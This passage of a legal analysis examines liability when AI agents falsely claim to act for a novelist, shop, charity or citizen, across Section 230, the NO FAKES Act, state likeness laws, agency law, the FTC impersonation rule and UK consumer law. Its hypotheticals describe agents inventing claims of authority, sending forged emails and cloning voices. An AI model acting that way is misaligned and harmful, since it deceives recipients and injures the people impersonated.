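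On May 19, 2026, a federal judge in California distinguished OnlyFans' own statements from its failure to police other people's. Section 230 barred claims that the company had merely helped the agencies to communicate, but not claims over its own promises of "authentic" connections and one-to-one chat, according to 43(B)log's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans* (2026).

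Those claims mostly failed for other reasons. The terms of service did not include the promise of direct messages, and OnlyFans had disclosed that third parties might be involved. According to internetcases' *OnlyFans "chatter" fraud case survives in part* (2026), the customers also had not specified which statements each of them saw and relied on. The judge permanently dismissed the fraud claims but let the customers rewrite two contract theories against OnlyFans. A privacy claim against the agencies continued because the chatters had allegedly seen fans' names, pictures and viewing choices.

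False endorsement law would not have helped these customers. *Lexmark* bars deceived consumers from suing under the Lanham Act, and the models had apparently agreed to let the agencies pose as them in messages.

The ruling matters for any service that vouches for agents. If a marketplace labels an AI agent a "verified representative," the label is the marketplace's own statement, and Section 230 would not protect the marketplace from liability for it, even if a user wrote everything else on the page.

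### Are the model's words someone else's?

Section 230 protects only against liability for information that someone else provided, and a model's output may not qualify. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the argument that the scammers had supplied the idea and said "that language is still the creation of Meta," as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

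On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements. Section 230 applied because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and pretend that the plaintiffs endorsed investments. The cases differed in whether Meta's software had written the message or only delivered it.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter consider *Bouck* unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit because Seeborg called the advertisements Meta's own creation when he could have relied on Meta's material contribution to them. The ruling came at an early stage, and in June he dismissed the case under a federal securities statute. The ruling is still a sensible reading of Section 230, which treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of it.

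Under this reading, it matters again where an agent's claim came from. If a user dictates "I represent the novelist" and the agent only sends it, the developer has a fair argument that the words are the user's, but that argument is much weaker if the model adds the claim unprompted. A deployer might say that the words came from the developer's model, but the deployer chose to use the agent and probably shares responsibility for what it wrote.

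There is also a risk that no one will be liable, because the developer and the deployer can each say they did not write the words, and the software cannot be sued. Reason cites a 2023 paper by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who warned that immunity for defamatory AI output would leave the victim without recourse. A Munich court avoided that result in a case about Google's AI search summaries, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and Google as a direct infringer.

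This question matters more to the charity and the citizen than to the novelist. If their false endorsement claims fail, they may have to rely on state torts such as defamation, which Section 230's intellectual property exception does not cover. If a campaign platform emails officials a comment signed with the citizen's name, Section 230 probably protects the platform when a client supplied both the name and the text. *Bouck* suggests that this protection does not apply if the platform's own AI wrote the comment.

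A platform that loses a Section 230 argument early must usually keep litigating, which may encourage some platforms to settle. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 protection.

### What an injunction would require

A court cannot order software to do anything, so it would address an injunction to the deployer. Since 2020, the Lanham Act has required courts to presume that a plaintiff who proves infringement will suffer the irreparable harm needed for an injunction, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

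A deployer might find an order like the one against Haycock hard to obey, because a model's wording varies between messages. The deployer could delete the novelist's name from the agent's instructions, block outgoing emails that contain it, or have a person approve them. Blocking a name entirely would also stop truthful references, such as a shopping agent saying which shop it buys from, so a court should not always require it. The simplest rule is the AI Village's ban on unsolicited email.

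The court could also require the deployer to write to the thirty publishers and correct the claim. Under the Lanham Act, a judge can require the deployer to file a sworn report, normally within thirty days, on how it has complied. If the agent repeats the claim, the deployer may be in civil contempt, which generally does not require a willful violation. Evidence that the deployer took every reasonable precaution would help its defense, but simply blaming the model would not help much.

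### When the deployer must give up profits

Courts may award a successful plaintiff the defendant's profits as well as damages, "subject to the principles of equity". In *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), Fossil had sold handbags that its factories in China made with counterfeit Romag magnetic fasteners. A jury found that Fossil had acted with callous disregard for Romag's rights, but not willfully. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff does not have to prove willfulness to recover profits, although the defendant's mental state remains "a highly important consideration".

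A plaintiff therefore has a much stronger case for a profits award against a deployer that designed the agent to claim authority than against one that did not expect the claim. A deployer that did not expect it but ignores complaints and leaves the agent running would come to resemble Fossil. Records of the instructions and complaints will be important evidence, and the deployer should expect a court to order it to keep them.

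A plaintiff can recover only the defendant's own profits. In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), the defendant had reported losses, but a trial judge awarded nearly $43 million by counting the earnings of property companies that had the same owner as the defendant but were not parties to the case. The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside but left open whether a judge could reach a similar sum through a clause that allows a "just" adjustment. A shop whose name an agent has misused therefore has reason to sue both the company that collects the sales revenue and the company that runs the agent, if it can show that both are liable.

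The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lifestyle Equities*. The trial judge had treated 10 percent of the Ahmeds' salaries as profits from the infringement, but Lord Leggatt held that ordinary pay for work is not profit. He also confirmed that a court can order an innocent infringer of a registered trade mark to hand over its profits. That is stricter than Lord Parker's rule for innocent defendants in passing off, so registering its mark would give the shop a better claim to profits from sales made before the deployer learned the truth.

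## Would digital replica laws cover an agent that only says it speaks for someone?

Digital replica laws protect a person's voice and face, so they rarely cover an agent that merely writes "I act for X". They still matter because they drop most of the requirements that defeat false endorsement claims, such as fame, goodwill and customer confusion. Under a bill now before Congress, a private citizen could sue if an agent spoke at a public hearing in a clone of the citizen's voice, but not if it typed the same words above the citizen's name.

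That bill is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced it on May 20, 2026. Neither of two earlier versions had passed, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text with a revised version in June.

### What the bill would prohibit

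The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-made, highly realistic imitation in which a particular person's voice or appearance is "readily identifiable". The replica must be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real ones whose fundamental character has been materially altered. An unaltered photograph is not a replica, so the bill would not have helped the models whose existing pictures appeared in the strip clubs' advertisements.

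Every human being would hold the right, even if they had never earned money from their voice or face. They could not sell it during their lifetime, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. That avoids a problem with trademarks in names and voices, which an owner can sell permanently. A person could license the right for up to ten years, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. Heirs would keep it for ten years after the person's death and could renew it as long as they kept using the voice or likeness publicly, up to 70 years. A record company with an exclusive contract could also sue over a replica of its artist.

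The bill creates liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, but not for creating one and keeping it private. It also creates liability for supplying a product or service that is primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual" without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A company that sells general-purpose voice software would not be liable for what its customers do with it, much as *Cox* now protects general-purpose services in copyright law.

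A deployer is also liable only if it knows that the material is an unauthorized replica or willfully avoids knowing. A platform that hosts other people's uploads normally becomes liable only if it receives a formal notice and leaves the material up.

The notice must identify the person and the material, and the sender must state a good faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as feasible. Sites built on user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the removed material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies exact copies. Under a clause described in IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), platforms otherwise have no duty to monitor what users post. The uploader can send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury, signed in person before a notary. The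 platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days unless the person depicted has sued.

A successful plaintiff would recover a fixed sum, or actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that came to more.

| Defendant | Fixed sum for an unauthorized replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the notice rules | $25,000 per work |
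| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations. They would have to award attorneys' fees to a winning plaintiff, but to a winning defendant only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The plaintiff would have three years from discovering the violation to sue. In *Souza*, the limit was one year from publication, which barred most of the models' state claims.

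A disclaimer that the replica was unauthorized or made by AI would be no defense, because the bill, unlike false endorsement law, protects people's control over their own voice and face.

### The same offer by phone and by email

Suppose the agent in the novelist example calls an editor using a clone of the novelist's voice and offers a new book, and another agent emails the same offer, signed with the novelist's name.

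| Requirement in the bill | Cloned-voice call | Signed email |
|---|---|---|
| Highly realistic, computer-generated representation | Yes | No |
| Readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness | Yes, to anyone who knows the voice | No, it carries only a name |
| Part of a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission | Yes, a transmission | Irrelevant without a voice or face |
| Made available to the public | Doubtful for a private call | Doubtful for a private email |
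| Deployer's knowledge | Depends on its instructions | Irrelevant without a replica |

The email does not meet the bill's definition of a digital replica. Even the phone call might not be covered, because the bill prohibits the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica. The clause ends with "otherwise making available to the public", which suggests that every act on the list must be public, and a call to one editor is not public in any ordinary sense.

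The novelist could answer with copyright law, where courts have interpreted similar words broadly. In *American Broadcasting v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming television performed the programs publicly, even though it sent each subscriber a separate transmission from a separate copy. Thirty calls to unrelated publishers could be public under the same reasoning. But Aereo's subscribers could all watch the same program, while each of the agent's calls is a different conversation with one person. Unless the agent played the same recording to all thirty publishers, calls in which it claims to be the novelist look more like private fraud than publication.

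This gap is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's argument for the bill. She told the Senate that it was a tool against online scams, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), but a fraudster with a cloned voice often calls one victim at a time. Congress could close the gap by extending the bill to private communications made to deceive the recipient.

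The knowledge requirement would protect some deployers even if the calls counted as public. A deployer who picked the cloned voice knows about it. But a deployer who asked the agent to get a book deal and learned afterward that it had imitated the novelist would not be liable for the earlier calls, and could avoid liability altogether by acting as soon as feasible to take the material down. Section 43(a) gives no such protection to an innocent deployer.

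An agent could also call an editor in an ordinary synthetic voice and say, "This is the novelist." An editor who had never heard the novelist speak would have no reason to doubt it. The novelist could argue that the name makes the voice "readily identifiable" as the novelist's. That reading is a stretch, because the bill elsewhere refers to the "resemblance" between a replica's voice and the real person's, and a stock voice need not resemble the novelist's. An agent that says in a stock voice that it represents the novelist does not even pretend to be the novelist.

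### Names, writing style and organizations

The bill does not protect names or writing style. The definition pairs voice with visual likeness and refers to recordings, images and performances, so a court would almost certainly take "voice" to mean sound, not a novelist's style. The Authors Guild still supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The bill would protect the Guild's members from fake interviews and audiobook narration in their voices, but not from the forged letters that Neal Stephenson disowned.

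The bill protects the voice and face of an "individual", who must be a human being, so it does not cover organizations. If an agent wrote to the council in the housing charity's name, the charity would have no claim under the bill. If the agent played the council a cloned recording of the charity's director opposing the shelter, the director could sue, but the charity could sue only if it had acquired rights from the director, for example through a license. Likewise, the shop owner's face and voice would be protected, but the shop's name, logo and photographs of its goods would not.

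Private citizens would gain most from this protection, which Coons said should be the same for Taylor Swift and for "an 8th grader in Wilmington". Many public bodies take spoken comments by phone and broadcast their hearings. An agent that used a citizen's cloned voice at such a hearing would communicate the replica to the public, and the citizen would not have to show that anyone recognized their name or that the agent was selling anything. A deployer that knew what the agent was doing would owe at least $5,000 if an individual or $25,000 if a company.

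The revised bill gives unknown people slightly less protection than famous ones. A defendant escapes liability if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. An unknown person whose voice happens to sound like an AI company's invented narrator would therefore lose. The exception should not help a deployer who deliberately cloned a particular person's voice.

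One part of the bill does penalize falsely claiming to act for someone. Anyone who sends a takedown notice on another person's behalf must state, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to do so. Knowingly misrepresenting that authority would cost at least $25,000 per notice, payable to the person supposedly represented, the uploader or the platform, depending on who was injured. Failing to consider in good faith whether one has authority counts as knowing misrepresentation. If an agent sent takedown notices as the novelist's representative without permission, its deployer could be liable even if the agent never cloned the novelist's voice. The rule covers only notices under the bill, so the agent could still claim to represent the novelist in letters to publishers without breaking it.

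### State laws that do protect names

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's name, photograph, voice and likeness. Someone who knowingly makes another person's voice or likeness available to the public without permission can be liable whatever the purpose, but someone who uses a person's name can be liable only if they do so knowingly and to advertise, sell or raise money.

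The act still fits an agent's email better than the federal bill does. An agent that offers a publisher the novelist's next book is soliciting a purchase, and the provision on names covers uses directed at any other person, not only at the public. Jane Smith, the unknown writer, could use the act too. The charity could not, because the act protects only individuals. The citizen would have a weak case because the forged comment sells nothing, but a much better one if the agent had asked for donations over the citizen's signature.

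California and New York mostly regulate digital replicas separately from the use of names. One of California's 2024 replica laws lets heirs sue over digital replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. The other voids certain vague contracts that let an employer replace a living performer's work with a replica. Neither would cover an email sent in a living novelist's name. California's older publicity statute might, because it covers knowingly using a person's name to solicit purchases.

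New York's 2020 replica statute, as first enacted, also covered deceased performers. It applied to replicas that were likely to deceive the public into thinking the replicas were authorized, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits avoided liability. Under the federal bill, a disclaimer would not avoid liability. New York strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025. A separate New York law restricts vague replica contracts, much as California's does. The state's Civil Rights Law, which allowed the Lovo actors' case to proceed, also protects living people's names, but only against use in advertising or trade.

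| Law | Voice and face | Names | An email selling a book in a living novelist's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Public replicas of anyone | No | Not covered |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Knowing public use of anyone's | Sales, advertising and fundraising | Probably covered |
| California's replica laws | Dead personalities; contracts with living performers | No | Not covered; the publicity statute may apply |
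| New York's replica laws | Deceased performers; contracts with living people | No | Not covered; the Civil Rights Law may apply |

The federal bill would leave these laws in place. It would override state claims over replicas in "an expressive work", such as a song or film, but not claims that existed on January 2, 2025, or state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The override covers only voice and likeness, so a state could still pass a new law against agents that misuse people's names.

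### Free speech and the fight in the Senate

Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Supporters argue that everyone should control their own voice and face now that software can make people appear to say things they never said. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for the bill, and Mitch Glazier, who heads the record companies' association RIAA, cited a figure that 92 percent of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes. That figure is evidence of concern about deepfakes, not of support for this bill's approach.

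Although the vote was unanimous, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports reservations from the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt and the Democrat Alex Padilla, mostly about free speech. Lee feared that the bill would "inadvertently chill free speech". Padilla thought it much improved but wanted its duties better tailored to music services, game developers and platforms of different sizes. Cruz questioned whether it did enough to protect parody made with AI, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

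Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, but on September 30 he stopped it on the Senate floor by objecting to Blackburn's request for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He asked whether the bill could catch satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated pictures and videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it posed no threat to free speech, and Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If Congress doesn't enact the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

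The bill had also become part of a larger negotiation, so its fate depends partly on issues unrelated to digital replicas. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a June proposal to pass the bill, along with online safety laws for children, in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Cruz later told Trump this package had no realistic chance in the Senate.

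The text already excludes replicas used for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", so Cruz's *Onion* example would probably survive in court. It also excludes news reports, fleeting uses and biographical works, though a biographical work loses its exclusion if it falsely appears to be an authentic recording. None of the exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. It is harder to say what would happen before a case reached court.

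Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that the bill rewards platforms for removing lawful material. The bill's penalties support her argument, since a platform that ignores a valid notice risks at least $25,000 per work but faces no penalty for removing a lawful parody. A politician can complain by email, while a satirist who contests the removal needs a notary and must then wait two weeks, by which time the parody may no longer be topical. The bill offers platforms some relief if they reasonably believed that the material was not a replica. Read literally, that relief doesn't cover a platform that knew the material was a replica but reasonably believed it was a parody.

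Supporters can point out that false notices also carry a penalty of at least $25,000, and that some large platforms, including YouTube and TikTok, back the bill. The penalty should deter careless complaints, but an uploader must sue to collect it. Extending the reasonable-belief protection to parody and the other exclusions would be a simple improvement.

A broader objection is that the bill punishes replicas that deceive nobody. It covers even honestly labeled replicas, so it goes further than the fraud laws that the justices in *Alvarez* distinguished from the medals ban. Its defenders can cite *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which the Court let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act, even though viewers knew what they were watching. A law limited to deceptive replicas would answer much of Cruz's concern and still cover the agent that poses as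 the novelist on the phone. It would do less for musicians, who also object to openly labeled imitations of their singing.

EFF, the digital rights group, objects that the bill could hurt the people it is meant to help, because performers may license their likeness to a studio or record label on poor terms. The bill's written description requirement and ten-year limit reduce that risk. But these limits do not apply to licenses under a collective bargaining agreement that addresses replicas, and a company could keep using a replica within the license's terms after the license ends.

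### Denmark and the United Kingdom

Denmark proposed a similar right through copyright law. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* describes a bill that would give people copyright over their face, body and voice. The government's 2025 draft covered realistic digital imitations shared without consent, with exceptions for parody and satire, and its protection lasted until 50 years after death. The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Like the American bill, the draft would not cover an agent that uses only a person's name.

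The British government has not yet chosen a model for digital replica law. Its March 18, 2026, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* considered replicas alongside the dispute over training AI on copyrighted works. According to Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times*, the government accepted that existing law may not deal adequately with replicas and agreed to explore further protection, possibly including a personality right or a digital replica right comparable to the American right of publicity.

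Ministers promised a consultation on replicas that summer, in a statement published by UK Parliament. On September 1, days after actors had called for protection against voice cloning, the government was still saying that it would consult (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*). The consultation had not opened by October 13, when Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the responsible minister to ask when it would launch and which department was now in charge of AI and copyright (House of Commons, 2026, *AI and copyright*). Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen have signed an open letter asking for personality rights, according to TechRadar's *Hollywood actors demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*.

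The choice between a replica right and a personality right would matter to the novelist and the citizen. A replica right modeled on the NO FAKES Act would add no protection against the forged email or the forged comment beyond what passing off provides. A personality right could include names and cover a citizen who has no goodwill. Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) argues that existing British remedies are insufficient, but considers it uncertain whether a separate personality right will follow.

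Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, has proposed a broader law than either. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she announced a bill for September 9, 2026, that would ban creating a person's "digital twin" without explicit consent. The provisional definition includes software that simulates someone's "cognitive performance" and has characteristics such as knowledge, personality or values. An agent built to write and negotiate as the novelist might qualify, even if it only produced text, but an agent that says "I represent the novelist" in its own prose would not, because it doesn't simulate anyone.

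The proposal also covers the profiles that platforms build to predict people's behavior, so it would affect much of the advertising industry as well as impersonators. Onwurah planned to introduce it under the ten minute rule, which lets a backbench MP propose a new bill in a short speech. Such bills rarely become law, but they can draw ministers' attention to a problem.

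## Which laws target false claims of authority directly?

Agency law deals with the claim "I act for X" more directly than trademark or digital replica law. It usually does not bind X to an unauthorized agent's promises, and it lets people who relied on those promises recover their losses from whoever made them. Consumer protection laws in the United States and the United Kingdom also prohibit false claims of affiliation or approval, but public authorities do most of the enforcement.

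### When an agent can bind the person it names

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), apparent authority depends on the principal's own words or conduct ("manifestations"), and the novelist has done nothing to suggest that the agent speaks for them. A publisher that accepts the agent's offer therefore has no contract with the novelist, however convincing the emails were.

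The novelist can lose some of this protection by staying silent. A person who knows that others mistakenly believe an agent acts for them, and might rely on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct it. Otherwise they are liable to anyone who justifiably relies on the mistaken belief and suffers a loss as a result. A novelist who hears about the emails from one publisher should warn any other publishers they know the agent has contacted.

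The shop faces a different risk, called ratification. *Agentic AI Part II*, an overview by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, explains that courts may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act as having authorized it. If the shop learns that the agent has been promising buyers free returns in the shop's name but keeps filling the orders, it may have to honor the promise. If the shop thinks the agent is an ordinary customer, it hasn't ratified the promise, because it doesn't know what the agent told the buyers.

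Apparent authority can also outlast real permission, because it ends only when third parties can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A charity that once introduced a consultant's agent to council officials should therefore tell the officials, as well as the consultant, when the arrangement ends.

People who give an agent access to their own accounts have less protection than the novelist. Recipients see the account holder's real address, and a court could trace their belief to the holder's decision to grant access. It is often harder to determine what the holder allowed. In FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem*, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner, and may or may not have meant to allow an unfamiliar merchant, a bundled subscription or a more expensive substitute. Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the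 principal wants. That test suits a human assistant, but for software a court would probably have to ask what a reasonable person would have taken the instruction to mean.

### The warranty of authority

A publisher that loses money on the false offer can sue whoever made it for breach of the warranty of authority. Anyone who claims to make a contract or statement on another person's behalf implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The rule comes from an English case, *Collen v Wright* (1857). Wright, a land agent, had signed an agreement to lease out a farm, honestly believing that the owner had authorized him. The tenant sued the owner and lost, then recovered the costs of that lawsuit from Wright's estate. Singapore has the same rule, according to Singapore Law Watch.

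The American lawyer Garrett Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that the agent's good faith is no defense. The third party must have relied on the agent's claim of authority and suffered a loss. The suit fails if the principal later ratifies the deal, if the agent gave notice that it was not promising it had authority, or if the third party actually knew that the agent had none. The third party's carelessness does not defeat the suit, so an editor who could have checked with the novelist's usual representative can still recover. In a false endorsement case, by contrast, the deployer could argue that careful editors are unlikely to be confused.

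Damages are meant to put the third party where it would have been if the claim had been true. Suppose a publisher pays the false representative a $50,000 advance and spends $5,000 preparing an announcement. It could recover the $55,000, and perhaps the profit it expected from the book, although profits from an unwritten book are hard to prove. A publisher that never reached an agreement could recover only its wasted costs.

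The warranty protects the people whom *Lexmark* excludes from the Lanham Act. The deceived publishers can sue under it, but the novelist cannot, because the agent made no promise to the novelist. The officials in the charity and private person examples would rarely have a financial loss to claim.

Software cannot owe the warranty. Kleinberger (2011), an agency law textbook, explains that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, although some scholars have suggested treating AI agents as "constructive agents". The article raises the possibility that agency is a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying its rules to more autonomous systems. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, took the position that AI has no legal personality, so liability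 must fall on people or companies (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

The deployer is therefore the obvious party to owe the warranty. If the software is the deployer's instrument, the deployer purported to act for the novelist when the software sent the email. Because good faith is no defense, the deployer would owe the warranty even if the model added the claim unprompted. A California statute, AB 316, strengthens this argument. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a claim, so the publisher would still have to prove the false promise, its own reliance and its loss.

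The answer is less clear if a company supplies the "publishing assistant" and a customer sends it to find a book deal. A court would probably look first at whom the email presented as the novelist's representative. If the email carried the company's name, the company made the promise. If it carried the customer's name, the publisher would have a better claim against the customer. The publisher might also sue the company, citing *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). In that case, a California federal judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a supplier of applicant-screening software had acted as its clients' agent. No court appears to have applied the warranty to an AI agent.

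A general notice that the assistant makes mistakes would probably not protect either of them. A disclaimer has to tell the publisher that the sender does not promise to have authority, and few publishers would negotiate after reading that.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The warranty is little help to someone who has lost $40, because suing would cost more. The FTC can act on behalf of many such people at once. Its *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since April 1, 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers. It also prohibits misrepresenting an affiliation with them, including "endorsement or sponsorship". Both prohibitions cover implied claims, and the rule defines officers to include agents.

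The FTC Act already prohibited this kind of deception, but the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) gave the agency a more reliable way to recover money after the Supreme Court restricted its usual method in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021). Violators may have to refund customers and pay civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. If each of the thirty emails in the novelist example broke the rule, the maximum civil penalty would be almost $1.6 million.

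The FTC Act allows civil penalties only if the defendant knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that its conduct broke the rule. Refunds do not require that knowledge. A deployer whose agent invented an affiliation might therefore have to refund customers without paying a penalty, at least until complaints alerted it to the problem.

The first cases involved fairly conventional frauds, including two student loan debt relief schemes and a company that collected debts people did not owe. In one of the debt relief schemes, the Nevada company Superior Servicing allegedly posed as the US Department of Education and took more than $45.9 million. A federal court halted the scheme and froze its assets. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Secures Permanent Ban Against Student Loan Debt Relief Scammer* (2026) reports that a proposed settlement announced in July 2026 would permanently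 ban one of the scheme's operators, Dennise Merdjanian, from debt relief and telemarketing.

The rule fits the shop best of the four invented examples. An agent that writes "our store" misrepresents an affiliation with a business, and the FTC would not have to prove that buyers recognized the shop's name. It would still have to prove that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a person's "choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". Here, that means showing that buyers cared who was selling to them.

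The rule covers businesses, defined as entities that provide goods or services, and the novelist is an individual. A novelist who trades through a company might qualify. An AI agent that claimed to work for a real literary agency would be covered more clearly, as would the scammers Writer Beware describes if they posed as an agency's staff.

The housing charity counts as a business because the definition includes nonprofits, but its letter to the council may not be material. The FTC could argue that a shelter is a service and that the letter affects the council's decision to provide it, but this stretches the definition of "material", which most naturally describes customers. The rule does not cover the citizen's case, because the citizen is not a business and the forged comment concerns a public policy.

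On the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed extending it. This second notice, also titled *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would have banned impersonating individuals. It would also have made suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. In the FTC's press release, Lina Khan, then its chair, said fraudsters were using AI to impersonate people "with eerie precision".

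The supplier provision would have mattered most to AI developers. Its "reason to know" standard resembles the one in *Inwood*, but the FTC could have enforced it without waiting for victims to sue. The FTC later decided not to pursue the provision "at this time" and limited a planned hearing to the proposed ban on impersonating individuals. As of September 2026, the published rule still had no provision on individuals. Adding one would help the novelist, but it would probably not help the citizen unless the FTC also changed its definition of "materially".

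### AI that implies it holds a health care license

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), approved on October 11, 2025, targets AI products that falsely appear to hold a health care license. State law already prohibited people from using terms or letters, such as "M.D.", that falsely suggest they are licensed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill applies those prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality".

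The word "functionality" covers what a chatbot tells a patient as well as what its maker puts in an advertisement. According to Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025), the law aims to protect consumers from misleading AI-generated advice, care reports and assessments. It applies directly to developers, so a licensing board does not have to prove that the developer helped someone else break the law, as the novelist would have to under *Inwood*.

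The state's health care licensing boards enforce the law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) supported the bill. The board planned to publicize it in a newsletter and work with the state's consumer affairs department on an enforcement code.

California's law concerns false claims of professional status, and an AI can break it without naming a real nurse or doctor. If an agent wrote "I am a nurse at the Lakeside Clinic", the false claim to be a nurse would break that law, and the false claim to work at the clinic is a claim of affiliation that the FTC rule could cover. California's law would not apply to any of the four invented examples, because none involves health care.

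### Approval claims in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* treats it as always unfair to claim that a trader or product has been "approved, endorsed or authorised by a public or private body" when it has not. The ban took effect on April 6, 2025. Unlike a claimant in passing off under Kitchin's test in *Fenty*, an enforcer does not have to show that the claim would have changed anyone's decision.

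These UK rules apply only to traders' dealings with consumers, defined as individuals acting mainly outside their business. The publishers in the novelist example are not consumers, and neither are the officials who receive the charity's letter or the forged comment. Only the shop example clearly falls within the Act, which covers a trader who promotes another trader's product to a consumer.

It is uncertain whether a one-person shop is a "body". If it isn't, an enforcer can rely on the Act's general ban on false information and on marketing that causes confusion with another trader's name, but would have to show that the practice was likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

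The Act also requires a trader who offers a product at a stated price to identify itself and anyone on whose behalf it acts, unless that is already apparent. An agent that sells the shop's notebooks without naming its deployer could break this rule even if it never claims to represent the shop. This is the most useful provision against implied authorization, because the enforcer can rely on what the agent omits.

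The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. The CMA advises businesses to check the agent's work regularly and correct problems quickly. It can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

A false approval claim can also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. A deployer has a defense if the offense resulted from a mistake or another person's act and the deployer took all reasonable precautions. If another person's act caused the offense, the prosecutor can charge that person, even if they are not a trader. A developer could in theory face such a charge if its model invented the claim, but the prosecutor would have to trace the claim to something the developer did or failed to do.

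Local trading standards officers and the CMA enforce the Act, and the shop cannot sue under it. The Act's consumer compensation provisions were not yet in force in April 2026, so buyers still had to rely on rights preserved from 2008 regulations.

### Criminal impersonation

Some older criminal laws cover false claims unrelated to a sale. In New York it is a crime to impersonate another person, or to act while pretending to be "a representative of some person or organization", in order to obtain a benefit or to injure or defraud someone. In *People v. Golb* (2014), New York's highest court upheld several impersonation convictions of Raphael Golb, who had sent emails in a New York University professor's name that made the professor appear to admit plagiarism. The court accepted that damage to a reputation can be a sufficient injury.

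This law could apply to both the charity's letter and the citizen's comment. California goes further and lets the victim of a credible online impersonation sue the impersonator if the purpose was to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Wiley, reports that states are also passing more laws against AI content that replicates a person's identity.

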